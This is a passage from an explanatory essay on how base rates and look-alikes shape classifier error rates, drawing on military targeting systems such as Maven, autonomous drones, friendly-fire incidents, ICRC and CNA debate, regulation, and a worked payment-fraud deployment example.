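| Ukraine in 2022, before retraining | Detection scores of 10% to 30% |

In the Philippines, the background was green instead of brown and the objects were different. In Ukraine, the software failed to recognise things in snow and could not tell a working tank from one whose turret had been blown off. The Americans collected new satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and companies retrained the software. The software's scores began to recover, but Manson points out that this took time, which an army may not have at the start of a war.

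These figures are too old to measure what Maven can do now, because companies have replaced the algorithms many times. They still show how far a classifier's sensitivity can fall in an unfamiliar place. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers in Army exercises saw smaller changes in performance when the weather shifted, and sometimes switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped.

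Only the Somalia figure bears directly on false detections, and none of the results gives the number per square kilometre, which a planner would need to estimate the false attack rate. That number matters because satellites cover so much ground. Suppose software searches 10,000 km² containing 50 tanks, finds 60% of them and makes one false detection per 100 km². It will report 30 tanks and 100 other things, so 23% of its detections will be right. If snow cuts its sensitivity to 20% and false detections stay the same, only 9% will be right.

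The comparison with analysts is also weak. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team had struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Team members also argued that the comparison was unfair, since software can search areas that no team of people could cover. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US military academy, says that algorithms can exceed people in scale but not necessarily in accuracy. Software that finds 60% of the tanks in a region nobody would otherwise have searched is still useful if someone has time to check what it finds.

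That time is shrinking. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000, and that Army leaders wanted to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If each decision needed only one of those 20 people, that person would have 72 seconds for it. One officer told Manson about approving the software's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Manson found that adding large language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and warned that the ability to cross-check them is eroding (GZERO Media, 2026).

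Newer results are mostly anecdotes. Since 2023 the Pentagon has gathered images of Chinese ships, and in 2025 it showed its most senior officer an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the demonstration worked only some of the time. On small boats with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens can disrupt tracking.

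### Drones that finish an attack alone

A person can still catch Maven's errors, but a drone that identifies and attacks a target by itself has no such check. The war in Ukraine has created a strong reason to build drones like this, because jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Many drones there now trail a fibre-optic cable instead, but Manson notes that the US does not expect this to work in a war over Taiwan.

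The risk of a wrong attack depends on how much of the task the drone does alone. In the simplest design, a pilot identifies and chooses the target, and software keeps the drone on course if the link fails during the final approach. The drone passes few other objects before it hits. A drone that searches for its own target passes many more. Suppose there are ten look-alikes per square kilometre and the drone would attack 10% of those it passed, or one per km² searched. If the final approach covers 0.01 km², the chance of a wrong attack is about 1%. A search of 5 km² would almost certainly end in a wrong attack unless the drone found a real target first.

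Public evidence from Ukraine does not show which of these cases is closer to reality. Manson reports that the US tried early versions of two autonomous weapons there, an aerial drone called Goalkeeper and an armed jet ski called Whiplash, but gives no error rates for them. Manson also says that automatic target recognition has not been successful on such drones. Part of the reason was that the software was late and hard to fit to many kinds of drone, so inaccuracy was not the only problem.

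American planners expect to accept more risk at sea than in a city. The argument, which Manson reports from interviews, is that once a war has begun and commercial ships have had time to leave an area, anything still there is probably hostile. Software would then only need to detect that something was there, without identifying the ship. The departure of commercial ships reduces the number of look-alikes and raises the base rate of hostile ships.

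The argument depends on the area being clear of other vessels. If it holds only 20 enemy vessels, a drone that attacks everything it detects makes no mistakes. If five fishing boats remain because their crews missed the warning, a fifth of the vessels it could attack are civilian, and software that only detects a vessel's presence can't distinguish them from enemy vessels. Manson adds that the attackers' own ships would also be at risk. The Gettysburg fired on American jets after a similar failure to distinguish friendly forces from enemies.

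### Decoys and camouflage

Clutter is accidental in most fields, but an enemy can also create it on purpose. Decoys, such as inflatable tanks, reduce precision by adding look-alikes to the scene, which raises the number of false attacks. Camouflage also reduces precision, because it makes real targets harder to recognise and so lowers sensitivity.

Suppose a weapon's software attacks 80% of real tanks and 60% of decoys. Against ten tanks and ten decoys, it attacks eight tanks and six decoys, a precision of 57%. If the enemy puts out 40 decoys instead of ten, precision falls to 25%. If camouflage then halves the share of real tanks the software recognises, precision falls to 14%.

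Accidental look-alikes do not adapt, but an enemy can study a weapon and design decoys to fool it. If it does, an error rate measured before the war may be far too low. A decoy that fools one weapon will probably fool others of the same type.

An attack on an inflatable tank wastes a weapon but usually harms nobody. Disguising military equipment as civilian is much more dangerous to bystanders. If an army hides missile launchers inside ordinary-looking lorries, every real lorry becomes a look-alike without the army adding any decoys. The attacker must then either let launchers escape or loosen the threshold for identifying a target and hit more civilian lorries.

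Fighting produces decoys by accident too. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up in flight, so defenders had to find the warhead among the pieces. The Defense Science Board noted that the missiles Iraq fired in 2003 stayed whole, which made them easier targets. Wrecked tanks can also act as decoys. If an army has destroyed half of an enemy's 100 tanks and its software can't tell wrecks from working vehicles, at most about half of its detections are worth attacking. Decoys can also fool friendly weapons. The Jarrett's gun fired on the Missouri because of chaff that the battleship had released to mislead an enemy missile.

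### The 2026 war with Iran

American forces have lost at least four aircraft to friendly fire since the US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Three F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March, and all six crew members survived. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that Congressional Research Service data list the three jets as friendly-fire losses.

US Central Command first blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" for shooting down three US F-15Es, which suggested a missile battery like the Patriots of 2003. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. If so, a human pilot apparently mistook the American jets for enemies. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* reported that the jets were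 shot down while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

Iranian pilots offered another explanation on state television, Binnie (2026) reports in *Iran conflict 2026*. They said they had flown two F-5 fighters into Kuwait to attack an American camp, and that their arrival caused the confusion. They have an obvious motive to claim credit, but if they are right, Kuwaiti pilots had good reason to expect hostile jets, and friendly jets became look-alikes.

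The fourth loss came on 4 December, when an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes Central Command blaming "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It is too early to know whether software contributed.

In Manson's book, a member of the Maven team who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011 said that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot" and that a machine "can't be worse than a human". The Kuwait losses support the view that people make terrible mistakes of this kind, but the Patriot losses show that machines do too. Deciding which is worse would require error rates for both in similar encounters, which neither Maven's supporters nor the accident reports provide.

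The deadliest known mistake of the Iran war, a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, may have had little to do with look-alikes. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the strike killed about 120 children. Maven was helping American forces strike quickly, and they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir, which makes Maven Smart System, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

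If outdated intelligence was the cause, the school did not need to resemble a military building. A record that wrongly listed the site as a target would have been enough, just as a harmless file on a platform's list of banned images leads the software to remove every copy. Moving the system to a place with less clutter would not correct such an error, nor would a more accurate image classifier unless someone used it to check the record. The risk depends on how old the records are and whether anyone rechecks them before a strike, which is harder when strikes come quickly. If 1% of the entries on a target list were out of date, 1,000 strikes would include about ten on the wrong places, however well the weapons worked.

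### What secrecy and disasters leave out

The public record of these cases is deliberately limited. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and the Navy blacked out many of the conclusions about the Gettysburg. Maven's budget is secret, and the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, according to Kraus. Probasco left details of the system out of a study of its development because soldiers still use it. The cause of the Kuwait losses is unlikely to become public soon, according to New Lines Magazine.

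Even a complete set of accident reports would be misleading, because investigators start with disasters. IFF failures look like a powerful cause because they contributed to both the 2003 and the 2024 losses, but the equipment had also performed badly on many days when nobody fired on a friendly aircraft. If it was faulty in every accident and on half of all ordinary days, learning of a fault would only double the odds of an accident, compared with a 20-fold increase if it was faulty on one ordinary day in 20. The reports contain too little information about ordinary days to determine which figure is closer.

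Success stories have the opposite bias. During one American raid, a Maven algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom every human observer had missed. People involved in the project have good reason to remember that raid, but it is little evidence of how often the software misses someone or reports a person who is not there.

Armed forces also investigate some errors much more readily than others. The loss of a jet is obvious, and the crew's colleagues will demand an explanation. A wrongly identified lorry may be recorded as a destroyed military vehicle unless someone on the ground disputes it. Near misses are also easy to overlook. The public learned that the Gettysburg had targeted a third jet only after investigators examined the loss of the first.

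## How deployment decisions can take the environment into account

People who decide whether to deploy a classifier can't wait for accidents to show how often it errs, and they disagree about what to rely on instead. Some would allow autonomous action only in places with few look-alikes. Others would allow it wherever the classifier makes fewer mistakes than people do in the same setting. Still others would have a person decide every grave action, whatever the classifier's error rate.

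### Keeping machines to uncluttered places

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants strict limits on where weapons may act alone. Its argument, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), starts from a commander's duty to judge whether an attack is lawful. A soldier with a rifle judges one target at a time. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know what will trigger it, and so has to judge in advance every strike it could make in the area while it is active.

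The ICRC thinks deployment decisions can take the environment into account only if rules limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of the operation, and the situations of use. It would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and would ban those that target people or have effects users cannot predict.

Limits like these directly lower the false attack rate. In the earlier example, a sensor searching 50 km² with one look-alike per km² had a 39% chance of making at least one false attack. A commander who cuts the area to 5 km², in a place with a tenth as many look-alikes per km², lowers that chance to 0.5% with the same sensor. Checking an area's size and counting the vehicles in it is also much easier than proving that a sensor has improved 100-fold.

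According to the ICRC, armed forces already follow similar limits with most autonomous weapons. They use these weapons where there are no civilians or put up barriers to keep civilians out, and an operator who can intervene supervises almost all of them. The exception is land mines, which the ICRC counts as simple autonomous weapons and which armies have used with far fewer restrictions. A field that is empty when soldiers mine it may be a pasture five years later, so limiting where a weapon operates does little without also limiting how long it operates.

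CNA, a US research organisation that works for the Navy, also recommends starting in easy environments (CNA 2018). It argues that diplomats have concentrated on the hardest problem, telling civilians from insurgents in a city. Under water and in air defence, civilians are rare or easy to identify. CNA proposes a "crawl-walk-run approach", in which armed forces begin in these easier settings and consider harder ones as they learn. The ICRC, by contrast, wants lasting limits on autonomous weapons and sees their spread to new places and targets as a danger.

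The main weakness of confining a machine to a place is that the place can change. An area without civilians can still contain friendly aircraft or decoys, and CNA concedes that air defence carries a risk of friendly fire. Under the crawl-walk-run approach, success in an easy place is weak evidence about performance in a harder one, where the look-alikes are of different kinds, so each step would need its own test. And if a machine would make fewer mistakes than soldiers in a city, keeping it out would lead to avoidable deaths.

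### Comparing machines with people in the same setting

CNA's report also argues for judging autonomous weapons by their results. Misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. In the main phase of the 2003 Iraq war, friendly fire caused 17% of US casualties. CNA therefore wants states to compare the rates of mistaken attacks by autonomous and other weapons. If the rate is lower for autonomous weapons, using them might even count as a "feasible precaution", which the laws of war require attackers to take.

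The same reasoning applies outside war. Amsterdam compared its welfare model with caseworkers on real applications, found it no better, and dropped it.

Measurement can also correct assumptions about a technology. CNA cites a study of Afghanistan in which armed drones had civilian casualty incidents at 10 times the rate of crewed aircraft. Many people had expected drones to be safer because they carry high-resolution cameras and weapons designed to limit damage to bystanders. CNA attributes the higher rate to a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing, not to the aircraft, and notes that the finding applies to that period and setting.

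But the drone study also shows how hard it is to make a fair comparison. If commanders gave drones the missions with more civilians nearby, part of the difference came from the missions. A fair test needs the same mix of targets and look-alikes in both groups of missions.

A deployment decision also has to account for how often the machine and people each act. A machine that has half the error rate of people but acts ten times as often will commit five times as many wrongful actions.

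The biggest difficulty is that grave errors may be too rare to compare how often people and machines make them. If people attack the wrong object once in 10,000 encounters, a machine would need about 30,000 encounters without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that it does better. An army in peacetime probably can't collect that many, though a payment company could collect as many transactions.

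### Requiring a person to decide

The best argument for having a human decide is that some of the relevant facts aren't in the sensor data. A building can become a military target because of how people are using it, and stop being one when they leave. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering has legal protection, but may still match the weapon's target profile. A target has then become a look-alike without any change that the machine was built to detect. The ICRC concludes that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgment, which "cannot be delegated to machine processes". On this view, a low error rate doesn't by itself justify leaving the judgment to a machine.

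CNA replies that having a person decide whether to fire is an unreliable safeguard, since people made the mistaken decisions in its Afghan examples. It would apply human judgment earlier, when an operation is being planned. From 2009, for example, international forces in Afghanistan worked harder to learn what normal civilian activity looked like in an area before operating there. This and other changes left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under pressure. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness.

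The ICRC and CNA are closer than this exchange suggests. The ICRC accepts a judgment made when someone activates a weapon, if the limits on its use are strict enough. For example, it does not ask for a person to approve every shot by a gun defending a ship from missiles. The two organisations differ over places where the limits cannot be strict. The ICRC would keep autonomous weapons out of these places, while CNA would consider allowing them if they had worked well elsewhere.

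A human decision is most useful when the person has information that the machine lacks and enough time to use it. Without these, requiring a human decision assigns responsibility for errors but doesn't prevent many of them.

### What existing rules require

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (DoD, 2023) requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected "in realistic operational environments". The weapon must also complete its attacks "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't must stop or get more input from its operator. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, points out that the geographic limit is new, since the previous version limited only the time. But the new version also weakened the standard of proof by replacing "ensure" with "sufficient confidence". The clause sets no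 error rate, and a commander could satisfy its geographic limit without counting the look-alikes in the chosen area.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from powers including the US and Russia blocked negotiations on a binding treaty at a UN conference in Geneva, which decides by consensus. Instead, governments agreed on 21 November 2026 that a group of government experts would draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide later whether to make it binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

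In September the same group had agreed on elements for such an instrument. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the group's definition, which covers any system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", causing loss of life, without an operator's intervention. This definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of where it is used. A ship's gun far out at sea and a drone searching for targets in a city could both meet it, so limits on the environment of use have to come from other clauses.

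An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called on states to limit the types of target, the duration, the "geographical scope" and the number of attacks that a weapon can make by itself, and to keep the weapon within "a defined perimeter". Limiting the number of attacks caps the harm directly, even if everyone has misjudged the clutter.

Civilian rules take the environment into account through a product's intended purpose. The EU's AI Act defines this purpose to include "the specific context and conditions of use", and requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" for it. Suppliers must declare that level in the instructions, but they could do so without telling a buyer what share of flags will be right, because that share depends on the buyer's base rate.

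The Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions by public authorities to grant or withdraw benefits, so it would cover a system like Michigan's. The list's credit-scoring category excludes the detection of financial fraud, and the Act does not apply to military systems. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

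Medical regulators authorise a device for a particular group of patients. IDx-DR, for example, is authorised for certain adults with diabetes. In the United States, an application to approve a high-risk device must describe "the patient population for which the device is intended". These limits restrict how the maker may market the device, but doctors can generally still use it on other patients, for whom its error rates may differ.

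Developers of self-driving cars have the most explicit concept for this, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. The standard from the engineering body SAE includes "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" among these conditions. A car might drive itself only on mapped streets, in daylight and without snow. If it leaves those conditions, it has to hand control to a driver or bring itself to a safe stop, depending on its level of automation. Other classifiers could have a similar domain. For example, a bank could let software freeze accounts only in one country, for certain kinds of payment and outside the holiday season, and refer everything else to staff.

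### A procedure, with an example

Suppose a payment company has 2 million accounts, 0.1% of them fraudulent. Its classifier catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 0.2% of the honest ones. The company could let the classifier suspend any account it flags, or only flagged accounts in a riskier group. This group consists of 50,000 new accounts that send large sums abroad, and 2% of them are fraudulent.

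| | All accounts | Riskier group, same error rates | Riskier group, closer look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Correct suspensions | 1,800 | 900 | 900 |
| Wrongful suspensions | 3,996 | 98 | 490 |
| Precision | 31% | 90% | 65% |

The narrower deployment looks much better if the false positive rate stays at 0.2%. But honest customers in this group may resemble fraudsters more than the average customer does, as the spectrum effect would suggest. The last column shows the results if the rate rises to 1%.

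To find out which column applies, the company should first estimate the base rate by thoroughly investigating a random sample of accounts from the group. If it finds 40 frauds among 2,000 accounts, the true rate is probably between 1.4% and 2.7%. Past fraud cases would be a poor substitute because they include only the frauds that someone noticed.

The next task is to list the look-alikes and count them. Staff who handle complaints will know many of the honest reasons people send large sums abroad from new accounts, and the random sample will show how common each one is. This is the commercial equivalent of studying normal civilian activity before a military operation.

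The company can then run the classifier on live accounts without letting it suspend any. The company records which accounts the classifier would have suspended and investigates them, along with a random sample of the rest to see what the classifier misses. Because these accounts stay open, later events can show who was honest. The existing fraud checks continue, so customers are no less protected than before.

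Suppose the trial finds the following errors among the 49,000 honest accounts in the group.

| Honest customers | Number | Share wrongly flagged | Wrongful flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a home abroad | 500 | 36% | 180 |
| Small traders paying new suppliers | 1,500 | 11% | 165 |
| Parents paying for studies abroad | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Everyone else | 45,000 | 0.1% | 45 |

The false positive rate is 1%, so the last column of the earlier table applies. Home buyers are 1% of the honest customers in the group but receive 37% of the wrongful flags. A test on all 2 million accounts would hardly have revealed the problem, because the overall rate would have been 0.22% instead of 0.2%.

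If the company considers a wrongful suspension three times as bad as a missed fraud, the cost rule requires a precision above 75%. Automatic suspension would have been acceptable at a false positive rate of 0.2%, but isn't at 1%.

The alternative is to refer cases to staff. This example counts a missed fraud as 1, a wrongful suspension as 3 and a referral as 0.25, to cover staff time and any money lost during the delay. It also assumes that reviewers miss 10% of the frauds they see and wrongly suspend 5% of the honest customers.

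| Policy for the riskier group | Total cost at a 0.2% false positive rate | Total cost at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the classifier | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suspend every flagged account | 394 | 1,570 |
| Refer every flagged account | 454 | 611 |

Automatic suspension is slightly better than referral when there are few look-alikes. When there are more, automatic suspension is worse than having no classifier, and the company should refer the flags instead.

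Combining referral with automatic suspension can reduce the total cost further. Suppose 150 of the 900 flagged frauds also fit one of the three look-alike descriptions. If the company refers every flagged account that fits a description and suspends the rest, it automatically suspends 750 fraudulent accounts and 45 honest ones, a precision of 94%. The total cost falls to about 466. Exempting customers who fit a description from checks would be riskier, because fraudsters would learn to pose as home buyers.

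After deployment, the company has to watch for change. Suppose it had found the lower error rate and allowed automatic suspension, expecting about 998 flags, and the number then rose to 1,390. The false positive rate might have risen to 1%, in which case 35% of flags would be wrong. Or the share of fraudulent accounts might have risen from 2% to 2.9%, in which case only 7% would be wrong. The company could not tell from the number of flags which had happened, but it almost certainly could by fully investigating 100 randomly chosen suspensions. It should decide beforehand how many errors in that sample will end automatic suspension, because managers may be reluctant to stop a system they depend on.

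### Making an environment less cluttered

When a classifier makes too many mistakes in a particular environment, its owner may be able to change that environment. Each method has drawbacks, which often fall on the people the classifier might mistake for targets.

Safe corridors keep friendly aircraft on agreed routes, so air-defense batteries encounter fewer of them elsewhere. A Patriot battery shot down an American jet in 2003, and CNA lists the decision not to set up corridors for returning aircraft among the missed opportunities to prevent the shootdown. But an enemy who learns a corridor's route can wait beside it or send missiles along it. Corridors may also lengthen flights, and a damaged aircraft may be unable to follow one.

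Identification signals make friendly objects easier to recognise, but when friendly objects far outnumber hostile ones, most of the objects that send no signal can still be friendly. If 99% of the 41,000 coalition flights in the 2003 war had answered the radio query correctly, 410 friendly flights would still have been silent, along with the nine Iraqi missiles. Treating every silent object as hostile would have been wrong about 98% of the time. Civilians may also have no way to send a signal, and an enemy may copy it.

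A fence or an exclusion zone removes look-alikes by keeping people out. This harms the people it excludes, such as fishermen who lose access to their fishing grounds. Anyone who misses the warning, like the fishing crews in the earlier example, is in more danger than before. The boundary also protects any target outside it.

Filtering cases before they reach the classifier raises the base rate. The payment company did this by choosing its riskier group, which contains only 2.5% of the accounts but half of the fraud. The other 1,000 fraudulent accounts are outside the group, and more fraudsters may move there once they notice the difference. At a 1% false positive rate, honest customers in the group are also five times as likely as those outside it to be wrongly flagged. If many of them are migrants sending money to relatives, the company should ask whether this difference in treatment is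 fair as well as efficient.

### Errors too rare to test

For the most serious actions, the acceptable error rate may be so low that a test produces no errors. The tester then has to work out how high the true rate could still be.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. A 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

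(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a classifier makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without an error, the rate could still be as high as 1%, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1%. If the test does produce errors, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 for one error, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three.

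Error rates are especially hard to estimate for small groups of look-alikes. If the payment company's trial had included only 20 home buyers and flagged none of them, the true rate of wrongly flagged home buyers could still have been about 14%, so a report of "no errors among home buyers" would have been accurate but almost useless.

The rule also limits how quickly a deployment can grow. A system with no errors in 3,000 cases could, at the upper limit, make an average of three errors in the next 3,000. If its owner wants to expect no more than 0.1 errors before the next review, it can handle only 100 more cases, a thirtieth of its record. If every stage passes without errors and each new stage is a thirtieth of the record so far, the record doubles in about 21 stages. CNA's crawl-walk-run approach would therefore be very slow if armed forces applied a standard this strict.

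Testing only on look-alikes can greatly reduce the number of test cases needed. Suppose one non-target in 1,000 is a look-alike and the classifier never mistakes any other non-target for a target. To show that it wrongly flags fewer than one non-target in 100,000, testers would need 300,000 random non-targets, but only 300 look-alikes. This works only if testers have a complete list of look-alikes, and they may miss the one that later causes an accident.

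Repeated trials can also give false confidence. If testers fly a sensor 100 times past each of 30 lorries, they have 3,000 results. But if each lorry either always fools the sensor or never does, those results are only as informative as 30 trials. Even if none of the 30 fooled it, a weapon using the sensor might still attack nearly 10% of lorries. Simulations have the same limitation, because even a million simulated encounters include only the kinds of look-alike that the programmers put in.

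These difficulties strengthen the case for limits that work even when nobody knows the error rate. A munition with one warhead can make at most one false attack per flight, however poor its classifier is.
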